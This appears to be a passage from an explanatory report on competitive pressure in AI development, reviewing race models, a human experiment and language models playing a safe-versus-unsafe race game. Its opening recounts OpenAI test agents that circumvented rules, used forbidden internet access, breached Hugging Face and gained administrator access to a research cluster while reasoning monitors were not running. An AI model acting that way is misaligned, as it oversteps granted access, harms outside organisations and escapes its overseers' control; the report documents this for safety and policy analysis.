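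OpenAI had given the agents long periods without supervision and, in some runs, far more computation for reasoning than its products offer. It had also left out safeguards that those products include, to find out what the models could do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Spending more time on an impossible task led the agents to make more attempts to get around the rules.

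OpenAI had monitoring software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. One team at OpenAI had noticed both the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not grasp the significance of these findings. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was affected. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were responsible.

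Hugging Face had to close the security holes, rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. Its chief executive saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said the case was likely to raise questions about liability. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*, from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. Each of them had to find out whether it had suffered damage.

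OpenAI also lost money and research time. In early August, Fortune (2026) estimated that the computing power for OpenAI's investigation cost between $4 million and $15 million. Parekh puts the company's yearly revenue at about $70 billion, so even the higher figure is less than two hours' revenue. The delay to research probably hurt the company more. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned run. It described the cost and delays as significant but gave no figures.

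OpenAI restricted the internet connections of its test environments, isolated them from one another more strictly and made monitoring compulsory for its most capable models during training or testing with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The first round of changes did not fully work. 华尔街见闻 reported that a configuration error briefly gave an internal model limited internet access on 2 September, and that OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its strongest models. Training resumed on 1 October, and KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that a ban on internet access was a condition of the restart. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from later that month, describes offline environments for its frontier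 models.

This is what we would expect from premise 2, because the incident greatly raised the loss OpenAI could expect from granting access. The agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, so the company was protecting itself as well as outsiders. We can't tell from this case whether OpenAI would have restricted access as much if the incident had harmed only outsiders. The restrictions also apply to research, and customers' agents can be just as useful with them in place.

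### Useful in itself, or needed to keep up?

An operator might grant access because it makes the work easier, or because rivals have granted it and are pulling ahead. These measurements support the first explanation fairly well, but they can't establish how much competition adds, because none of them records what an operator's rivals were doing.

The strongest evidence that usefulness alone leads people to grant autonomy comes from individual users. Someone who turns off approvals saves time whether or not anybody else does the same. Anthropic noticed that the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and suggested that people had been working on hobby projects over the holidays and then returned to more tightly defined tasks at work. If so, some of the longest unsupervised runs came from people with no competitors. But this explanation is a guess, and the decline could also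 have come from Claude Code's user base doubling in the same weeks.

Some of the pressure to use AI inside large companies comes from managers. Meta aimed to have agents assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025, according to internal documents cited in TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Google has included AI use in performance reviews, according to a Business Insider report relayed by Claw Times. Managers would have little need for targets if agents obviously saved every engineer time. They may set targets because engineers need a push to learn a tool that will help them later, or because they fear falling behind other companies.

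Google DeepMind decided to let some teams use Claude Code, a direct rival's product, and TechSpot says the decision caused friction among employees. A laboratory might accept that friction because the tool is good, or because it fears falling behind if its engineers work more slowly than Anthropic's. OpenAI said it had reduced the safeguards in its July tests to measure what its models could do. It did not mention pressure from rivals, but a company has little reason to volunteer that.

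A researcher could separate the two motives by checking whether companies loosen their agents' permissions soon after a competitor does, when the agents haven't changed. They could also compare operators that use the same agent for similar work, some with close rivals and some without. The jobs would have to carry similar risks, since a water utility with no competitors may tightly restrict its agent only because the agent's mistakes could poison people.

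## A simple model of teams that trade safety for speed

Companies act for many reasons, so their conduct rarely shows how much of it comes from competition. A mathematical model can leave out the other reasons. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong and colleagues that was published in a journal in 2016, describes a race in which every team wants a safe result and takes risks only because another team might win.

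### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team's capability, c, is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum, μ, equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

The winner's system works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team wins safely, each loser gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

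The quantity μ measures how much capability counts compared with recklessness. A team that drops every precaution adds 1 to its score. If μ is 1, that equals the whole gap between the weakest possible team and the strongest, so the weakest can catch up by abandoning safety. If μ is 10, abandoning safety closes only a tenth of the gap.

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium in three situations: no team knows any team's capability, not even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's.

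### When no team knows how strong it is

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to a situation where teams do not know their own capability, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would lead to it.

Suppose the teams are identical and all choose the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

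The cut changes who wins only if the team would otherwise have finished less than ε behind its best rival. The team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere on a range of length μ, so this happens with probability ε/μ. Winning instead of losing raises the team's expected result from (1 − e)s to s, a difference of es. The expected gain from the cut is therefore (ε/μ) × es.

But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and the cut raises by ε the chance that its winning system causes a disaster. The expected loss is therefore ε/n.

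While the gain is larger, the team keeps cutting, and while the cost is larger, it adds precautions. In equilibrium the two are equal:

es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

When μ is below en, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). When μ is en or more, even a team at full safety would lose at least as much as it gained by cutting precautions, so every team takes complete precautions and the risk is zero.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected value is 0.25, a half chance of winning times a half chance that the win is safe. Neither of these changes would help a team if the other stayed at 0.5. Cutting its safety to 0.4 would let it win 59.5% of the time but lower its expected value to 0.238. Raising its safety to 0.6 would reduce its chance of winning to 40.5% and its expected value to 0.243.

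If both teams took complete precautions, each would have an expected payoff of 0.5. But either team could then raise its own expected payoff to 0.536 by cutting its safety to 0.9, so complete safety does not last. When both teams cut safety to get ahead, they halve their expected payoffs, and neither becomes more likely to win. This has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, except that teams choose from a sliding scale of safety instead of between two options.

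### When teams know more

Suppose next that each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others'. Its safety now depends on x. A stronger team still scores higher, so the strongest team always wins.

Each team again weighs the gain from cutting safety against the loss. A team with capability x would have won anyway with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that all the others are weaker. That chance is small for a weak team, so it has little to lose by cutting safety. A cut of ε lets a team pass rivals that are slightly more than ε stronger, since stronger rivals also take more precautions. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is the straight line s = x/k, where k = en − e + 1.

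When all capabilities are public, only the top two teams matter. Suppose their capabilities differ by Δ and the leader's safety is s. The runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which gives it an expected utility of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected utility is (1 − e)s. The two are equal when s = Δ/e. If the leader took more precautions than that, the runner-up would undercut it, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e. With a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 at enmity 1 and 0.4 at enmity 0.5.

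These are the full solutions. Safety never exceeds 1. The last column applies when μ is too large to meet the condition in the column before it.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster | Risk for larger μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), if μ < en | 0 |
| Own capability | x/k | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k), if μ < k | kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), if μ < e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

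At μ = 1 they give the following risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

These results are useful for seeing the direction and strength of each factor's effect, but they are not forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or e for real developers.

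### Rivals, enmity and information

More rivals make the race more dangerous because each team becomes less likely to win. A cut in safety is just as likely to turn a defeat into a victory with five ignorant teams as with two, but it is less likely to spoil a win the team would have had anyway, because the chance of such a win falls from one in two to one in five. When capabilities are public, extra teams also shrink the average gap between the top two.

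However, adding teams can lower the risk when information is private and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. At enmity 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend merging teams over dividing them, because dividing would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could somehow forget what they knew about each other.

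Enmity raises the risk because it increases what a team loses when a rival succeeds. For two ignorant teams at μ = 1, halving enmity removes the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology, or agreeing on common aims. The windfall clause, a later proposal for developers to promise to give away part of any enormous profits, also aims to lower enmity and draws on the same model.

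But under the private-information formula, with two teams and μ = 1, the risk falls only to one third as enmity approaches zero. A weak team wins only against a weaker one, which would have taken even fewer precautions, so letting the weaker team win instead would make nobody safer.

The result about information attracted attention because it is counterintuitive. A team that doesn't know how it compares with its rivals can't tell when cutting corners would be worth the risk. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting them, and if two teams know they are nearly equal, each has a strong reason to take less care than the other.

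The report's abstract claims that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. The results support only part of this. Risk is never higher when teams know nothing about capabilities than when they have private or public knowledge, but in the third row of the table, making private knowledge public lowers the risk from 0.56 to 0.42. At enmity 1, public information is riskier than private once μ exceeds 1. With two teams and μ = 3, for example, the risk is 0.15 with private information and 0.30 with public. For the winner to have taken risks under private information, every team needs to be weak, which quickly becomes rare as μ grows, whereas under public information only the top two teams need to be close in capability.

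Armstrong and colleagues are more careful in the abstract of the 2016 version, where they say that the model points to ways of making AI development safer "should these results persist in more realistic models".

### Which assumptions matter

Each team chooses its safety level once, at the same time as the others, so it cannot respond to their choices. Suppose instead that in the case with two ignorant teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, one team could visibly commit to a safety level of 0.6 before the other chose. The second team's best reply would be about 0.56, up from 0.5 in the original game, because it is now likelier to win and so has more to lose from an unsafe win. The risk of disaster falls from 50% to about 42%. The team that committed also gains, as its expected result rises from 0.25 to 0.276, though its rival gains more.

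*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines commitment in a model where companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a company that can convincingly commit to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Making a convincing commitment is hard because a company that could quietly return to its old pace would be tempted to, and its rivals know that.

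Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies sometimes deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage and sometimes wait too long because each would rather learn from a rival's experiment than run its own. Teams in Armstrong's model don't have the option of waiting for a rival to go first. In races with many rounds, teams can also punish and reward one another.

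In the 2013 model, a disaster leaves a team with 0, so the most a team can lose in one is the value of a safe win. At enmity 1, a rival's safe win also leaves the team with 0, so a team that expects to lose would be no worse off in a disaster. If the disaster is human extinction, treating these outcomes as equally bad seems wrong for almost any rivalry between companies. Roussel and colleagues let the harm exceed everything the winner could gain, and also replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice between pausing and racing at an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. They say these two changes make it possible that each side would pause if it trusted the other to do so. The 2013 model doesn't allow for that possibility, so using it to show that restraint is hopeless would be circular.

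But companies may keep racing even when a disaster would badly hurt everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical market size, companies keep racing even though achieving human-level AI has a negative expected value for them. If the others keep racing, a company that drops out still suffers any catastrophe and gives up its chance of winning.

The assumption that safety always reduces speed is easy to vary. If each precaution slowed a team only half as much, the effect in the case without information would be the same as doubling μ. Two teams at μ = 1 and enmity 1 would then take complete precautions. By this reasoning, research that reduces how much precautions slow teams could be very valuable. If a precaution also made the system work better, teams would adopt it without encouragement. However, *Announcing the SPT model web app for AI governance*, which introduces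 an interactive model of the trade-off between safety and performance, warns that technical safety research alone may not be enough.

The model also has nobody outside the race to set rules or impose penalties. Within the model, a regulator who could enforce complete safety would do very well, because every team would lose the same amount of speed and the strongest would still win. But a real regulator would have to know what complete safety required. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find mixed results for less direct measures. More competition leads companies to put more of their resources into speed, so consolidation can help. Restricting computing power can backfire when there are few companies, since a company with more resources can put more into safety as well as speed. A cautious public AI project could offer a safer route to the technology and encourage private developers to take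 more care.

### When luck helps decide the winner

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) also question the assumptions that the team with the highest score always wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster.

Their model has two states, with capability, safety and enmity defined as before, but a lead now makes winning only more likely, not certain. A state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0, each state has an even chance. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 73% at m = 5 and 88% at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100%, as in the original model.

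Luck makes cutting corners less attractive, because a small gain in score no longer guarantees a win. When decisiveness is very low, states take full precautions whatever they know. Above that level, risk rises with decisiveness if states have no information or only private information. With public information, risk is also higher in a race without luck than in a coin toss, but in simulations it dips slightly when decisiveness (m) is very high.

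The result about information changes more. With μ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private only when m is above about 6, where a lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time. At lower values of m, publishing capabilities makes the race safer. This happens because near-ties cause most of the danger under public information. When two states are level, a little luck greatly reduces what either can gain by undercutting the other, so both quickly add precautions. Under private information, the danger comes from states that think they are weak, which respond to luck much more slowly. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private information.

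How much the switch matters depends on the parameter values. With the same values of μ and enmity, the 2013 formulas give a risk of 49% in a race without luck, whether information is private or public, and 20% when teams have no information. At these values, having any information affects the risk much more than whether that information is private or public.

The race becomes more dangerous when the losing side can also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues model this by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's precautions. Each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it has less reason to take them. For two ignorant states with μ = 1 and enmity 1, in a race without luck, the risk is 50%, as before, if only the winner's precautions count. If both sides' precautions count equally, each side halves its safety to 0.25 and the risk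 rises to 75%. This case is arguably closer to AI, where several developers run experiments with powerful systems at once. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any developer had won the race.

In *Information in risky technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager support their model by pointing out that leading AI labs publish their results and still invest heavily in safety research, contrary to what the 2013 model predicts. The 2013 model does predict that two teams will abandon safety if they know they are exactly level. But spending on safety research is poor evidence of low risk, since a lab can fund a large safety team and still release a system too early.

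The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues present fit their theory only loosely. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles, but by 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 to its 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues present this as a race that better information might have prevented. They use Sputnik to show that information can also spur a race. The Soviet launch in October 1957 showed the Americans that a close rival was ahead, and they launched their own satellite within four months. There are four cases in all, one for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information. These can't test the model, especially as nobody measured how decisive the races were. The missile race was also mainly about numbers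 of weapons, and only partly about unsafe development.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as a field matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb required ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the uncertainty was far smaller, and the United States was soon spending heavily to build one first. If AI follows the same course, openness about capabilities would help early on but become dangerous near the end, when each developer knows what it has to do and who is close behind. But a developer would have to recognise this point while it was still racing.

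### Warnings, and signs of restraint

In all of these models, teams either have information or lack it, whereas real developers also decide what to reveal. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found evidence of a dangerous capability and can warn the people who could defend against it. A rival also learns from the warning that the danger is real, which makes hurrying less attractive, and that the laboratory has probably made progress, which makes catching up more valuable. If the second effect is larger, the rival sometimes speeds up.

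Laboratories with the most valuable leads have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. Paying laboratories to report hazards produces more warnings but can make rivals more likely to speed up after each one. Still, Ding shows that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk when a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident that would harm it too. This is because such a laboratory would keep quiet if it expected its warning to do more harm than good.

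There is some evidence that news of progress provokes rivals. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. He does not claim that Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026 had such an effect, because public records can't show whether it did.

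Information about whether a rival is holding back has a different effect from information about how strong it is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each stop developing for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further, both stop. If detection takes long enough, both may race until disaster is certain, because neither can count on the other to follow its example in time. Faster detection doesn't always help, because when the companies are moderately unsure whether their rival is rational, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

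In a second model, the companies can change speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that when the danger is moderate, two companies can keep to a safe pace only if neither can hide its internal models for too long. Suppose safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development, and internal models stay secret for six months. A company that secretly went at full speed would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival noticed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR report on their internal progress. In the 2013 model, the same report could be harmful, because two closely matched teams would learn exactly how close they were.

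## Races over many rounds, in theory and in experiments

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, but real developers release one system after another, see what their rivals do and can change course. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues modelled a race over many rounds to find out when unsafe development spreads among competitors and when it leaves them worse off. If it doesn't leave them worse off, a rule against it might do more harm than good.

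### How an unsafe habit spreads

In the model, two developers must each complete W steps. In every round, each developer plays Safe or Unsafe. A Safe move costs c and advances the developer one step. An Unsafe move costs nothing and advances it s steps, where s > 1. The two also divide a market income of b each round in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize, B, which they split if they tie.

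A developer that plays Unsafe risks a setback, in which it loses everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is p for a developer that always plays Unsafe, and half that for one that plays Unsafe half the time. Unsafe play in a given round may also be exposed, with probability q, in which case the developer loses that round's income.

Suppose b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and q = 0. Two Safe developers earn 1 each per round, and two Unsafe developers earn 2 each. If only one plays Unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the Safe one earns 0.6. A developer therefore earns more in any single round by playing Unsafe, whatever the other does, and the only drawback is the risk of a setback.

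Han and colleagues simulated 100 developers racing in pairs. Each developer always played Safe, always played Unsafe, or played Safe first and then copied its rival's previous move. Developers imitated each other rather than working out their best strategy. Occasionally, one compared its results with another's, and the better the other had done, the more likely the first was to copy its strategy. This method, called evolutionary game theory, was first used to study contests between animals.

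With q = 0, developers with the two fixed habits earn the following amounts per round on average:

| | Against always Safe | Against always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| Always Unsafe | (1 − p)(sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) | (1 − p)(sB/(2W) + b/2) |

### Short races

In this model, a race counts as short if the prize far outweighs the income earned along the way. With B = 10,000 and W = 100, the prize is worth 100 per round and the market is worth only 4, so the terms with b and c hardly matter.

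Two Safe developers then earn about B/(2W) each, and two Unsafe ones earn (1 − p)sB/(2W). The Safe pair earns more if (1 − p)s < 1, or p > 1 − 1/s. At s = 1.5, the threshold for p is 33%.

Roughly, Safe spreads if it does better than Unsafe against a rival who is equally likely to be either. A Safe developer earns B/(2W) against a Safe rival and almost nothing against an Unsafe one, who takes the prize. An Unsafe developer earns (1 − p)sB/W against a Safe rival and half that against an Unsafe one. The Safe payoffs add up to more than the Unsafe ones when p > 1 − 1/(3s), or 78% at s = 1.5.

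| Risk of a setback (s = 1.5) | Habit that spreads | Habit that pays better if both have it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe | Safe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation is needed only in the middle range. Above that range, developers play Safe anyway, and below it, a rule would slow developers who all gain from going faster.

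Both games described at the start appear in the middle range. Up to a risk of 67%, a developer with a Safe rival earns more by playing Unsafe, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 67%, it is an assurance game, but Unsafe still spreads until the risk reaches 78%, because a Safe developer who meets an Unsafe one loses nearly everything.

More competitors make the problem worse. With five developers in each race, the middle range runs from 33% to 94%, because a single Unsafe developer can take the prize from the other four.

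Whether unsafe development can be collectively beneficial depends heavily on whose welfare is counted. Han and colleagues define social welfare as the racers' average earnings. At a risk of 30%, two Unsafe developers earn 5% more than two Safe ones (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05), so by this measure a 5% gain justifies a 30% chance of ruin. If each setback also cost outsiders as much as it cost the developer, the threshold above which safe development is better would fall from 33% to 17%. If each setback were a catastrophe, the threshold would be close to zero. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which one developer's setback destroys its Safe rival's earnings. The thresholds for short races stayed the same, but only because the Safe rival had already lost the prize and had few earnings left to destroy. The argument against regulation at low risk is reasonable for failed products and bankruptcies,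 but it does not apply to disasters that harm everybody.

### Long races

With W = 1,000,000, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so market income decides the outcome. Two equally fast developers split the market evenly whatever their speed, so speed no longer affects which habit is better for both. Without detection, two Safe developers each earn 1 and two Unsafe developers each earn 2(1 − p), so Safe is better for both when the risk p is above 50%.

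A developer who plays Unsafe against a rival with the copying habit gains an advantage for one round, and then the rival plays Unsafe for the rest of the race. In a short race this doesn't deter the developer, who still wins the prize. In a long race, the copying habit displaces always Unsafe once the risk exceeds 25%. Detection also favors safety. If half of all Unsafe moves are exposed, always Safe beats always Unsafe even when a setback is impossible.

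Without detection, the dilemma is reversed when developers face a risk between 25% and 50%. They tend to play Safe, although both would earn more by cutting corners. Han and colleagues suggest that a regulator should encourage risk in this case, but they again count only the racers' earnings.

"Short" and "long" describe the size of the prize relative to ordinary income, and have little to do with how much time a race takes. Two AI companies with the same sales could therefore behave as if they were in different races if one expected superintelligence soon and the other expected to sell software for decades.

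A regulator may not know which kind of race it faces, or how large the risk is. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, summarises later work on this problem. Penalising all unsafe play reduced it in the middle range, but also where the racers gained from it. An alternative was to let developers make binding safety commitments to each other, and to penalise only those who broke them. That produced mostly safe play in the middle range without stopping risk-taking below it. This approach requires somebody who can detect and punish breaches.

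### Unequal competitors

In the original model, every developer is equally likely to race any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead placed up to about a thousand developers on networks, where each races and imitates only its neighbours. Giving every developer four neighbours changed almost nothing. Unsafe play in short races fell markedly when a few developers, the hubs, had a great many connections and most had few, although the middle range did not disappear.

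The likely reason is that neighbours copy a successful hub. A Safe hub therefore ends up racing Safe rivals and earns well, whereas an Unsafe hub ends up racing Unsafe rivals and earns less. The improvement depended on hubs being richer because they added up their earnings from many races. It almost vanished when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of neighbours.

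They then replaced some of the best-connected developers with ones that always play Safe. In short races, a few such replacements sharply reduced unsafe play among the other developers. In long races, replacing only the best-connected developer, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make everybody play Safe, including when the racers would have earned more by taking risks.

This is a poor description of frontier AI, where a handful of labs all compete with one another, though it might describe an industry with hundreds of companies that watch a few very large ones. Imitation also helps only if the careful company does well, because companies in the model don't copy habits that lose money.

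### When the leader waits

None of these habits depends on who is ahead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can adjust their speed based on their positions in the race. A disaster would end both companies' profits, and its likelihood depends on how far the leader's AI has advanced beyond what safety research can handle. Safety research advances at a steady rate, g, a fraction of the companies' top speed.

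In the cautious equilibrium, the follower goes at full speed, because danger depends only on the most advanced system and the follower adds none until it catches up. The leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the safe limit, then waits for either safety research or the follower to catch up. When the two are level, they move at the pace of safety research if they are at the limit, but keep racing if they are far beyond it.

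Both companies would earn more by keeping to the safe pace than by racing forever if the yearly risk of disaster from racing is greater than the growth they give up by slowing down. Suppose that profits grow by 10% a year when both go at full speed, and that safety research moves half as fast. Keeping pace with safety research then gives up 5 percentage points of growth, so it is worthwhile if the risk is above 5% a year. This counts only lost profits, so companies that also cared about other people would stop racing at a lower risk.

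But caution is not always stable, even when it would leave both sides better off. When risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and caution is not. When risk is high, only caution is an equilibrium, and at intermediate levels either can last. Faster safety research makes caution easier to sustain, but it does not eliminate the racing equilibrium even when it advances almost as fast as AI.

A follower that speeds up is therefore harmless in this model. But in the race that Han and colleagues describe, playing Unsafe is the only way to go faster, so a developer that falls behind has to take risks to catch up.

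### What people did

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a version of that race for money. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants, and 340 finished. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes' work and could earn a bonus of up to £5.

The software paired each participant with a stranger, and each played a company. They earned the round payoffs given above (1, 0.6, 2.4 or 2) in units worth 2p. The winner also got a prize of 100 units, or £2. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so nobody knew which round would be last. Players could see each other's last move, progress, earnings and risk.

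A setback wiped out a player's earnings from the race, and only the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer one. The probability of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The table shows the expected earnings, in units, of a player with a fixed habit, and how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe choices |
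|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56.4% |

In the 10% group, a player choosing between always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe does better with Unsafe, whatever the rival does. In the 60% and 90% groups, that player does best by matching the rival, as in an assurance game. But players could also mix the two moves, and a little risk was tempting in every group. A single Unsafe move against a rival who always plays Safe wins the whole prize, and in a nine-round race it carries only a 10% risk, even in the 90% group.

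People did not play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had registered that prediction before collecting data. The difference was 0.027 standard deviations in the opposite direction and could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.84). People who chose riskier gambles in a separate task did not play Unsafe more often either.

The researchers added the 10% group after seeing these results. This group chose Unsafe more often than each of the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation, and the differences were just statistically significant (p = 0.049 for each comparison). But South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. Neither difference was significant once nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk were adjusted for.

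### Falling behind, and facing an unsafe rival

The findings about rivals come from exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns after their predictions had failed. The clearest pattern was that people responded to their opponent's last move. Their odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. People who played Unsafe in the first round also tended to play it more later, though this link was weaker.

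Even the response to opponents is less certain than it first appears, because two players in a pair may play alike without reacting to each other. In a second analysis, which allowed each pair its own level of Unsafe play, the estimated response to the opponent after a player's own Safe move fell by more than half and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter, so those behind took more risks. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another that left out the player's first move (p = 0.11). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect was reversed, with leaders slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. Cause and effect are hard to separate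 because playing Unsafe is how a player gets ahead.

Earlier research gives the idea support beyond this experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han cite contest experiments in which people often took greater risks when they had little chance of winning, or when the winner received more of the reward. The effect varied with the rules and the participants.

The theory predicted the players' choices badly. With its standard settings, the researchers' evolutionary model predicts Unsafe play 99% of the time when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% when it is 60% and 2% when it is 90%. It came close to the real figures only when its simulated players paid little attention to who was earning more and often switched habits at random. The real players may have been confused, bored or reluctant to choose something called "Unsafe", and the model treats all of these as noise.

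### Language models in the same game

A month later, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* how language models played. They tested two models from OpenAI (GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano), three from Google (Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5). Each model played against a copy of itself.

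Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The models also responded differently to risk. For five of them, Pham and colleagues give the rate at each maximum risk:

| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
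| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 made the sharpest distinction, playing Unsafe almost always at 10% and almost never at 90%. Its choices fit the payoffs better than people's did.

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but similar averages can hide different patterns of play. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening five rounds of every game into 11 common patterns. People used all 11, whereas 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what a person would do next. The same was true for Claude Sonnet 5, but the opponent's last move barely helped predict what GPT-5-nano would do.

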